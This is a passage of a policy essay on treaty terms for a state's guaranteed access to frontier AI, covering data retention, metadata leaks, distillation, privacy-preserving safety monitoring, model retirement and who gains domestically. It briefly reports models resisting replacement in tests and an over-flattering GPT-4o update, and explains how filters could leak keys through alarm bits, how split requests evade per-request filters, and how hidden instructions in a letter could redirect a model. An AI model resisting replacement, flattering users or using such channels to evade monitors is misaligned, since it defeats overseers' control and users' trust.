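Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on API customers' data without permission. OpenAI keeps its safety logs for up to 30 days by default. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for its Fable and Mythos models, even for customers whose earlier agreements let them opt out. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can normally read the stored text. If a filter flags an exchange, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot edit records the access. Anthropic may keep the filter's scores for up to seven years.

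Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after it replies. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters, and it may keep the text itself if a filter flags it or the law requires it. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read exchanges that its filters flag. A treaty should limit that power to named accounts and a fixed period, or a government could lose its confidentiality on the provider's suspicion alone.

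### When a court forbids deletion

In 2025 the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even to logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

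OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that this would break its commitments to people, businesses and governments, but Wang refused to reconsider. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that the agreed change also excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. In October, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September, according to its own *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

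The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, but not API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. It would have covered a draft that an official had pasted into a personal account, even if the official's ministry used the zero-retention service.

Some chats then went to the other side's lawyers. In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that these logs excluded those of business, education and API customers. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. A recipient's data immunity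 should therefore cover private lawsuits as well as criminal investigations.

### What volume and timing give away

Usage records remain after the text is deleted. OpenAI classes account details, user profiles, bills and usage statistics as "system data", and may store them outside the region a customer has chosen. The invented state could pay OpenAI's 10% surcharge for regional data, about $50 million a year, and still have no say over where OpenAI stores its usage records.

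Usage records can reveal who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company identified three Chinese AI developers that were using Claude through false accounts. Using data such as the requests' origin and timing, it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared MiniMax's activity with that company's product plans. A provider could apply the same methods to a foreign ministry.

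A debt office might send about 400 requests on a normal night, with a standard deviation of 60. If it sends 900 on the Sunday before a devaluation, more than eight standard deviations above normal, an observer can guess from the count alone that something is coming. Topic labels would narrow the guess. The filter results that are kept even under zero retention might show that a public-health laboratory had begun asking about a dangerous virus, days before the government announced an outbreak.

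*Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, showed that an outsider watching only encrypted traffic could often tell from the size and timing of the data packets whether a chatbot conversation concerned a chosen topic. OpenAI and some other providers responded by adding random text to their replies.

Account records can also leak separately from conversations, for example if a thief breaks into a provider's billing system. Zero retention does not protect these records, because it covers only prompts and answers. A leaked list of a government's account holders can show which officials work on a subject and whom to target with a forged email.

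The state could hide much of this by sending all its requests through one national gateway, which would replace officials' names with changing codes and mix the ministries' traffic. The provider would still know that each request came from an approved country. The gateway could also add dummy requests to hold the most sensitive ministries' traffic at twice its average, which would hide any surge up to that level. If those ministries used a thousandth of the state's tokens, this would cost about $500,000 a year.

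### Why providers want to look

A gateway that merges thousands of anonymous users looks to the provider much like the proxy networks used for distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but rivals can distil them too. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

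Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but other sources broadly support its account. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named the same three companies and three others in a joint advisory of September 2026. The advisory's dates may be unreliable, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of that year. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found Chinese organisations using American models' output for training.

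Each request in such a campaign can look harmless. One typical prompt asks for expert data analysis and becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Hackers can also split their work across requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A filter that checks each request without storing it would miss the connection.

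The number of requests would not reveal someone using a national account to distill the model, because the hypothetical state sends 16 million requests in about 14 hours, assuming 10,000 tokens per request.

A state could also use distillation to get around a promise not to develop frontier AI. The invented state receives about 500 billion tokens of answers a month. Training an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on one month's answers would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit that the MIRI draft sets for further training of an existing model. The resulting model would not match the frontier, but it could be much better than anything the state could build alone, and inspectors who counted only computation would find no breach. The treaty should say which distillation it permits, because a small model that sorts tax forms seems harmless but a general-purpose imitation of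 the supplied model does not.

A foreign company can read any cabinet papers in the recipient's prompts unless the recipient keeps them secret. But if every prompt is secret, the provider loses a defence against copying of its model, and its home state loses evidence that the recipient is keeping its promise not to develop its own frontier AI. The recipient also loses monitoring that can catch thieves using its stolen credentials.

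The treaty should bar providers from secretly altering their answers to suspected distillers. The American agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" in such cases. If a provider mistook a hospital's traffic for distillation, doctors would get worse answers without knowing it. A provider that suspects distillation should refuse the request openly.

### Monitoring without reading

OpenAI is trying filters that give the customer the full alert but tell OpenAI only its category and severity. Under this system, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose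 to show it the evidence. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and sends alarms to the customer's staff. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but is less suited to a treaty. If a government ordered the distillation itself, the alarm would go to that government's own staff, so an access guarantee needs alarms that reach both sides.

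Thirty days of the invented state's logged text comes to about 33 terabytes, which costs around $8,000 a year to store. Letting the monitor read each exchange once would add about $36,000 a year, at a typical cloud charge of 9 cents a gigabyte. But Anthropic's batch service does not accept new jobs under this arrangement, so a state that used it for everything would lose the $75 million a year it saves by sending 30% of its work in batches. The state should therefore use the stricter arrangement for sensitive prompts and leave work such as translating published laws outside it.

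Local logs also collect a lot of training material in one place. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that distillers can buy conversations from third parties, which is hard to stop. The state could save the model's answers anyway, but its logs should still expire after 30 days. The provider could detect edits to the logs by keeping a short digital fingerprint of each exchange, which would no longer match if someone changed the text.

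Confidential computing goes further by keeping the text encrypted in the machine's memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Before sending a prompt, the ministry's software requests a signed fingerprint of the programs loaded on the chip. The software releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of the programs both sides approved. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this slowed Nvidia's H100 by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. A 7% slowdown would add $14 million a year to the cost of serving the invented state. The study tested much smaller models than today's best, so the slowdown for a frontier model could differ.

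The *TEE.fail* attack showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection. The fingerprint proves only which software is running, and that software could leak data. If each alarm had 64 possible combinations of category and severity, it would carry six bits, so a filter built to leak could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 43 alarms. The state should inspect the filter's code and cap the number of alarms. Each update changes the fingerprint, so both sides have to approve the software again. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private-computing team, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

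People will need to review some of the filter's alarms. Each side could appoint reviewers with security clearance from the recipient, and they could read flagged exchanges together in the recipient's country without taking copies. If the filter wrongly flags one in a million of the hypothetical state's 10 billion yearly requests, it will produce 10,000 false alarms a year. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every false alarm, the work would require about three full-time staff. At an error rate of one in 100,000, it would require about 30 people and cost nearly $4 million a year. If the recipient refused to show an exchange, the provider could suspend the account that sent it but not the national service.

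### Checking a provider's denial

Suppose a ministry finds the other side unusually well prepared for a negotiation, and suspects that the provider's staff read its prompts or that the provider trained a model on them. The provider may truthfully deny both, since the other side could have worked out the ministry's position on its own, but the ministry cannot check the denial without further rights.

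A treaty should give the recipient state a live copy of the provider's record of staff access, which would partly answer who reads the state's data. Anthropic already keeps such a record for the text it retains from its newest models, and eligible customers can add audit logs. To test whether the provider trains on its prompts, the state could plant invented facts in them, such as a customs code with a random twelve-digit number, and ask each new model about those facts. A model that produced the number would be strong evidence of training. A wrong answer would prove much less, because a model may not remember something it saw once. A neutral auditor should therefore also be able to search the training data for the planted text.

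## How long should the guarantee last, and what happens when models are retired?

A recipient would have new models to question in this way several times a year, because providers replace them quickly. Deprecation is the announced retirement of a model version, after which customers can no longer use it. The table shows how long some recent models lasted and how much warning their users got.

| Model | Time in service | Notice |
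|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months, to August 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months, to November 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 16 months, to December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months, to January 2027 | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months, to December 2026 | 1 month |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks, to October 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks, to December 2026 | 2 weeks |

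Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available until at least November 2027, a year after its launch, though such dates are tentative. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns call for less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1.

Google now often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one automatically. It redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash in October, although the model's introductory price was supposed to last until the end of the year. In September, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. Six weeks later it announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements.

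Governments plan over much longer periods than a single model lasts. European Union law normally limits framework agreements, which set the terms for repeated public purchases, to four years. The American nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates runs for 30 years. If each model lasts 14 months, a state would have to change models three times during a four-year agreement and about 25 times during a 30-year one.

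### How a better model can break a working system

A public application depends on model behavior that no contract mentions, such as how answers are formatted. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs worked. The newer version was therefore better at programming, but it would still have broken any software that ran its answers directly.

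A new model can also fail on cases the old one handled correctly, even if its average score is higher. In a 2024 study at Apple, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues counted these failures, which they called "negative flips". A model that improves from 90% to 94% might fix seven cases in every hundred and break three. A benefits office with a million claims a year would then make 30,000 new mistakes, on claims where its staff had learned to trust the system. Echterhoff's team found a training method that reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so providers could make them less common.

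Some changes are obvious only to users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after the new version did well in automated tests and user trials, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too flattering. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after protests. VentureBeat describes a passionate movement to keep the model, and one critic saw that movement as proof that the model was too good at pleasing people. Attachment can also have more practical causes. On the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a developer asked the company not to retire two speech models because "familiar voices matter".

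Other changes break the software around the model. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Google's replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro changes how the model calls other programs. Google's replacement for Gemini 4 Argon costs the same per token but can do more reasoning on hard tasks, so users may pay more and wait longer.

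An error message at least alerts the ministry to a problem. Private DevOps (2026), a technology company's blog, warns that refusals and output formats can change without an error message, and that a team may learn of the change weeks later from a complaint.

### Retesting and the price of long support

Suppose the invented state runs 40 public applications, and each forced change costs $250,000 for retesting and repairs. If models are retired every year, the state pays $10 million annually. Supporting each model for two years would halve that. Both amounts are small compared with the $700 million the state gains from AI each year.

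Short notice may do more harm than the bill. If one team needs three weeks to retest an application, it can finish two within Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days and eight within OpenAI's six months. The state would therefore need 20 teams to meet Anthropic's deadline, but only five to meet OpenAI's. Starting early is also risky, because the recommended replacement can change. In mid-2026, according to Private DevOps, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who started early might have had to test twice.

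Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. An old model with few users wastes a lot of that capacity. Suppose the 40 applications use 1% of the state's tokens, and serving those tokens normally takes $2 million of computing a year. After everyone else has moved on, the provider would have to keep a rack of 72 chips and a spare for this state alone, at about $9 million a year, plus perhaps $1.5 million for engineers. The extra year of support would cost the provider $8.5 million more than serving the same tokens on a current model, and would save the state one $10 million round of testing. The net saving of $1.5 million is hardly worth negotiating over.

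The extra cost per state would be much lower if several states stayed on the same version. Four states of this size could share the spare rack and the engineers, which would reduce the extra cost to about $4 million each. The makers of Ubuntu, a free operating system, choose one release every two years for long support, and an AI provider could do the same for all its treaty customers.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a limited form of long support. For models launched before September 2026, its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least a year of service and six months' notice, but lets the model's developer raise the price for the last three months or more. Customers can use Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AWS until April 2027, over four months after Anthropic retired it from its own API. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this final period, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list charges $6 per million input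 tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the ordinary rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). If the invented state could buy a full year at double its usual $5, it would pay an extra $5 million for the 40 applications and avoid $10 million of testing.

Some of AWS's terms could cause problems for a government. A customer who doesn't use a retiring model for 15 days may lose access to it, which could affect a service that marks school exams once a year. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* provides for six months' notice in most cases but only 45 days in others. The service terms that ConductAtlas reproduces also allow AWS to discontinue any model at any time with notice.

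An old model may remain vulnerable to attack. A letter to a benefits office could contain hidden instructions to approve the claim, and attackers have longer to find wording that works on a model that never changes. Retraining the model to resist would create a new version that needs the same tests. The treaty should instead let the provider update the filters around a fixed version, and withdraw the version if it has a serious flaw that filters cannot contain.

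The state should not keep its critical uses on an old model to save on testing. By the earlier estimate, each month of lag would cost $21 million a year, far more than it would save. For those uses, the state needs to run the old and new versions side by side for a time so that staff can compare their answers on real cases. Buying every token for critical uses twice for three months would cost about $1.25 million.

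### What to do with retired weights

| Remedy | Benefit to the state | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' support for a fixed version | Saves $5 million a year | About $4 million a year for one state, or $2 million each for four |
| Six months with both versions running | Time to test with five teams | Little, if other customers still use the old version |
| Right to test before a change | Finds failures before the public does | Early access and some staff time |
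| Preserved weights | A way back if the new version fails | About $250 a year to store, much more to run |
| Weights released at retirement | Applications can keep running without the provider | Possible misuse and exposure of trade secrets |

If an application fails an agreed test, the provider should keep the old model version available, perhaps for up to six months, while it works with the ministry to fix the problem.

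Preserving weights is cheap, and Anthropic already does it. On 4 November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The promise does not include running the old models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

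Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to API customers on request, and hopes to reopen other old models eventually. A treaty could give states the right to have a retired version running again within, say, 48 hours of a failed change. This is not far from current practice, since OpenAI sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

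It is harder to get providers to release the weights. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by late July Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed an industry letter supporting open weights. But a model that retires after 14 months is usually well behind the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by about four to seven months, so its weights would add little to what the recipient, or a thief, could already download. They would still let the 40 applications run unchanged, and they would be useful to a state that had agreed to avoid Chinese models. A provider worried about its trade secrets could deposit the weights with the escrow agent that guards against a political cut-off, instead of giving them to the recipient.

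### A longer promise for a weaker party

A state that closes its laboratory begins to lose the people who could restart it. If 15% of its researchers emigrate or change fields each year, 44% remain after five years and 20% after ten. Those who stay will have less and less experience with current methods. As restarting becomes harder, the guarantee becomes more valuable to the state, and the provider can ask for more when the agreement is renewed.

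A renewal date would normally help the recipient as well, because the home state wants the restraint to continue and the recipient can threaten to resume development. That threat is less believable once the recipient has closed its laboratory, so a five-year guarantee in exchange for the closure is a poor deal unless the agreement also sets the terms from year six onward.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, with a review conference every five years. The non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make a later extension depend on progress in disarmament. They can complain at the review conferences, but several of these have ended without agreed conclusions.

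The home state could promise access for as long as the recipient's restraint lasts. Providers cannot plan their products decades ahead, so each could sign a five-year contract that extends by a year on every anniversary unless one side objects. The recipient would have at least four years' warning before a contract ended. Every two years the parties would review quantities and replace outdated products, and if they could not agree, the existing terms would continue.

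The recipient can slow its own decline by employing engineers to retest applications, run the standby site and fine-tune open-weight models within the treaty's limits. A team of 50 at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. The country would keep people who know how to run and replace a model, though not a frontier laboratory. ORF Middle East similarly argues that a state should worry more about keeping the option to change models than about which one to choose.

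Leicht suggests that allies jointly keep at least one weaker developer, such as Mistral, in business to fall back on after a cut-off. He warns that copying the leaders may become more expensive while the leaders take most of the revenue, and that governments may force their own offices to use a worse product to protect the company. The allies would do better to pay the developer openly for being on standby.

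### If the provider fails or is sold

A company can fail long before a treaty expires. Under American bankruptcy law, a failed company can usually abandon its remaining contracts and leave customers to claim damages alongside its other creditors. In 1988 Congress made an exception that lets customers with licences to intellectual property keep using it and enforce any related escrow agreement. An API customer has bought a service and has no copy of the model to keep using. The recipient should therefore get a licence to the weights when it signs, to take effect only if the provider stops providing the service.

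Anthropic's promise to preserve weights would also end if the company ceased to exist. A buyer might want the company's chips and staff but not a discounted contract with a foreign government. The treaty should require any buyer to take over the guarantee, and require the home state to block a sale that excludes it. If nobody buys the company, the home state should find another provider of equal quality and pay any difference in price, because it is the only party likely to still be there in thirty years.

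### Ending the agreement

The right length for a wind-down depends on what the recipient has to replace. With five teams, the invented state could move its 40 applications to another supplier in about six months, and a year would leave room for tenders and mistakes. A state that gave up a serious laboratory would need to order chips, find electricity and recruit researchers before it could train a model. Three or four years seems reasonable for that, based on the four years Leicht allowed for a joint allied project. Even that much time could not fully restore what the state gave up, because the cost of catching up rises with every delay.

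The recipient should be free to start rebuilding as soon as the other side gives notice, while its access continues. This would worry the home state, because a frontier model could help the recipient build its own. North Korea acquired nuclear technology while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty requires only three months' notice.

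The side that ends the agreement should therefore bear most of the burden. If the home state or provider withdraws, the recipient should get the full wind-down period and keep its access to new models throughout. If the recipient withdraws, or inspectors find that it broke its promise, it should get six months of access to the version it already uses, enough to keep its hospitals running while they switch to other systems.

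## Who inside the recipient state gains?

The invented state's ministries, companies and residents want different things from the guarantee, and some would be better off without it. The earlier calculations leave out these differences because they treat the state as a single customer that gains $700 million a year.

| Group | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries | Faster, cheaper services | Independence, if another ministry holds the contract |
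| Security services | Cyber defence, faster analysis | Secrecy, if a foreign company runs the model |
| Large firms | Lower costs | Little, since they can buy AI without a treaty |
| Small firms | Expertise they can't afford to hire | Customers, if larger rivals get the tokens first |
| Students and households | Tutoring and advice | Privacy, and practice at doing the work themselves |
| Local AI companies | Better models to build products on | The right to train a frontier model |
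| Workers whose tasks are automated | Better tools, if they keep their jobs | Pay or employment |

About $495 million of the yearly gain comes from the 1 trillion tokens used for emergency medicine and the power grid. Residents share that gain widely because anyone may need an ambulance, although a village with no clinic gets little of it. The other 99 trillion tokens yield about $205 million, which goes to whoever uses them. Suppose large firms use 50 trillion, schools and households 20 trillion, small firms 15 trillion and ministries 14 trillion. If a token is worth the same to every user, large firms gain about $104 million a year and small firms $31 million.

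Who holds the contract can change who gains. A finance ministry that buys for the whole country can put schools first, or its own projects. A licence held by the education ministry doesn't help companies. If everyone can buy directly from the provider at the treaty price, officials can't favour their friends, but firms with engineers and cash will probably take most of the supply.

A discount also goes mostly to the heaviest users. If the treaty takes $1 off each million tokens, large firms get $50 million of the $100 million saved. Fuel subsidies have the same flaw. In 2012, economists at the International Monetary Fund found that the richest fifth of households in developing countries received about six times as much from these subsidies as the poorest fifth. The state could instead charge users the market price and pay every resident $10 a year.

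### Factories, expertise and customers

Forethought offers a reason to hope that countries importing AI could stay prosperous. A model creates economic value only when combined with complementary inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small fraction of the value they created, and AI companies selling similar products may push each other's prices down. Since most of the complementary inputs are outside the United States, much of the gain should go to people outside it too.

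The argument is about where assets are located, but who owns them also matters. A factory in the recipient state may belong to shareholders in Chicago, who would receive its extra profits. Forethought was also thinking of countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, which have many more factories and well-known brands than a poorer state does. Expertise may not remain a complement to AI either. Clients need an experienced tax adviser while somebody has to check the model's answers, but if the model becomes reliable enough, they can use it instead of the adviser.

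Who gains within the country depends on how much the firms that use AI compete. Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to cut the cost of preparing a client's accounts from $100 to $60. In a city with twenty rival firms, clients will eventually get most of the $40 saving through lower fees. If the firm has no local rivals, its owner can keep the saving. The clerk who used to do the work may lose income in either case, which is why Dennis and colleagues list, among the main concerns behind benefit-sharing, the concern that gains will go to owners of capital rather than workers.

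The invented state's $700 million gain doesn't count the wages lost by workers like the clerk. If a quarter of the $1.2 billion that AI is worth to the state is wages employers no longer pay, the country's own workers lose $300 million, and the country as a whole is only $400 million better off until they find other work. Turning down the guarantee would not protect all of these workers. Customer service is already a common automated use of Claude's API, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), so a country with many call centres could lose foreign clients whether or not it signs.

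### When the seller keeps the gain

When providers have spare chips and customers can switch easily, competition pushes the price of routine work down from the $7 per million tokens that users would pay towards the $2 it costs to provide. The price cuts of 2026 are a sign of this, though Anthropic's revenue was still about twice its computing bill. During a shortage, providers have little reason to undercut each other, and they or the owners of the chips keep more of the gain.

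The guarantee can weaken competition by naming a single provider or by requiring the state to avoid Chinese models. Without a cheap open-weight model to switch to, routine users might have to pay that provider up to $7 per million tokens instead of about $2.50, which would add up to $445 million a year to their costs.

A local reseller can also keep the gain. If a company has the exclusive right to resell the model, buys at a treaty price of $4 and sells at the market price of $5, it makes $100 million a year and users save nothing. The state could license several resellers, or let users buy from the provider directly.

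### Who already uses AI

AI use is spreading almost everywhere, but unevenly. The table combines Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), with internet figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency (ITU, 2026).

| Measure | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI tools, ages 15–64 | Global North, 28.8% | Global South, 16.2% |
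| Internet use by national income | High-income countries, 93% | Low-income countries, 32% |
| Internet use by place | Urban, 82% | Rural, 63% |
| Internet use by sex | Men, 79% | Women, 74% |
| Mobile phone ownership | High-income countries, over 95% | Low-income countries, 57% |
| 5G coverage | High-income countries, 86% | Low-income countries, 4% |

Microsoft (2026) estimated AI use in the first quarter at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap has since widened by half a percentage point, although use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South. The estimates leave out AI features built into other software (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026), so they miss much of the AI use in offices.

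Income explains part of the difference. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person typically has 0.7% higher use of Claude per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

Language also seems to affect who uses AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes some of the growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to models' better performance in Asian languages.

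A country's total AI use can be high even when most of it comes from a narrow group. India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second to the United States, but Anthropic reports that adoption there remained concentrated. The gap between men and women in AI use may be smaller among people already online. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that, among users whose names they could classify, the share with typically feminine names had risen from 37% to about half in eighteen months.

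Cheap tokens don't help someone without electricity, a phone or a signal. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income. Someone who exchanges 20,000 tokens of text a day uses only about 2.4 megabytes a month, less than a thousandth of the average for a mobile subscription in a low-income country. The obstacle is getting online at all, so in such a country the state may reach more people by giving the model to clinics and farm advisers than by giving everyone an account.

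### Estonia's school licence

Estonia shows how far use can lag behind access even in a well-connected country. Its AI Leap programme offers about 20,000 upper secondary students an app based on ChatGPT, designed to respond with questions instead of finished work. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that students got access in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow AI in formal teaching. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them, about 19% of all eligible students, used the app each week. In May the education minister said about half of the students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic.

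These numbers are respectable for a voluntary programme in its first months. But 64% to 90% of students already used commercial AI tools for schoolwork, so the licence probably changed how they used AI more than whether they used it. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that students did not want the state-backed app. Researchers are running a randomised trial to see whether it helps them learn.

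The app also replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. In a national student survey described by Better Internet for Kids, 1,247 of the 8,043 completed questionnaires were in Russian. An Estonian-only app may support the government's aim of teaching everyone in Estonian, but it could serve those students less well than the commercial version.

Companies adopted AI without any national licence. The share of Estonian firms using AI rose from around 14% to 23.4% in a year, according to the OECD.

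### More code, little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not.

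The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort substitute for each other only weakly, with an elasticity of 0.25. (At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.) A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what that implies:

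output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI produces and H is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI arrives. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, output rises by 24%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. But if A rises to 2.8 and the firm also increases human effort by 20%, output rises by 47%.

This supports Forethought's view that complementary inputs are valuable, and it suggests that a state should spend money on people as well as tokens. A benefits office that drafts decisions three times as fast gains little if the same two officials have to approve them all. But the study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and other work may have fewer bottlenecks.

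Experienced people also seem to get more from the tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study with data up to the end of 2024, in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced group became more productive. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after accounting for the task, model and country, though Claude judged success and people who had found it useless had presumably stopped using it. Still, a ministry that pays for accounts but not training may mostly help people who are already skilled.

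### Surveillance, patronage and local developers

Cheap access also makes surveillance cheaper. If every resident of the invented state sends 50 messages a day of 30 tokens each, reading them all would take a model 5.5 trillion tokens a year and cost about $27 million. In a 2023 study of China, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, which then reduced protest.

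A treaty can forbid mass surveillance, but the privacy protections that keep a foreign company from reading cabinet papers also make violations harder to detect. The ban can keep the best model from being used for surveillance, but it can't stop the state from spying, because an open-weight model could read the same messages for about $4 million.

Patronage would be easier to hide. If the treaty price is $3 per million tokens and the market price is $5, the right to buy 10 trillion tokens a year at the treaty price is worth $20 million a year. A minister could give that right to friendly companies without the gift appearing in any budget. Even money from a lender with auditors can be diverted. Jørgen Juel Andersen and colleagues found that World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries coincided with increases in those countries' deposits in offshore havens equal to about 7.5% of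 the aid.

Local developers are likely to resist the deal openly, because a laboratory that has to abandon its main project could lose everything its investors paid for. Companies that build products on other people's models have the opposite interest and might support the deal. The routine gain of $205 million comes to about $20 per resident, which is too little for most people to campaign for.

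### Allocation rules and outside conditions

Reserving tokens for schools and small firms protects these users from being outbid, but they may not use the full reserve. If the invented state reserves 35 trillion tokens and they use only 15 trillion, the state could be paying for 20 trillion that nobody uses. Unclaimed tokens should return to the common pool each quarter.

An independent board, appointed by parliament for fixed terms, could divide the rest. It could auction the large firms' share, which would leave officials little room for favours. If those firms bid $6 per million tokens for 50 trillion tokens a year, and the state paid $5 per million, the auction would leave $50 million a year for training and for workers who lose their jobs. An auction for everyone would shut out poorer users, so the reserve has to be set aside first.

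Publishing who received the tokens, and at what price, costs almost nothing and would let journalists and rival firms spot a company with a suspiciously large allowance. The reports should be quarterly and should group the security services' figures with those of other departments, because detailed usage records can reveal what a government is working on.

Developers need money or other work. Paying 200 researchers $200,000 a year for three years would cost $120 million, about a sixth of the state's gain in one year. Some researchers could join the team that maintains the country's standby systems. The investors will want more, and the home state should contribute. Some of the compensation should go directly to the researchers, because otherwise the company's owners may keep it all.

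A home state might want to make some of these rules a condition of access, but many governments would object to foreigners deciding how much AI their schools get. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that "sharing" can resemble dependency. Wiaterek and Snoeij also expect states to have stronger incentives to fix inequality at home than between countries. That is plausible for a government that fears losing an election, but less so for one that stays in power by rewarding its supporters.

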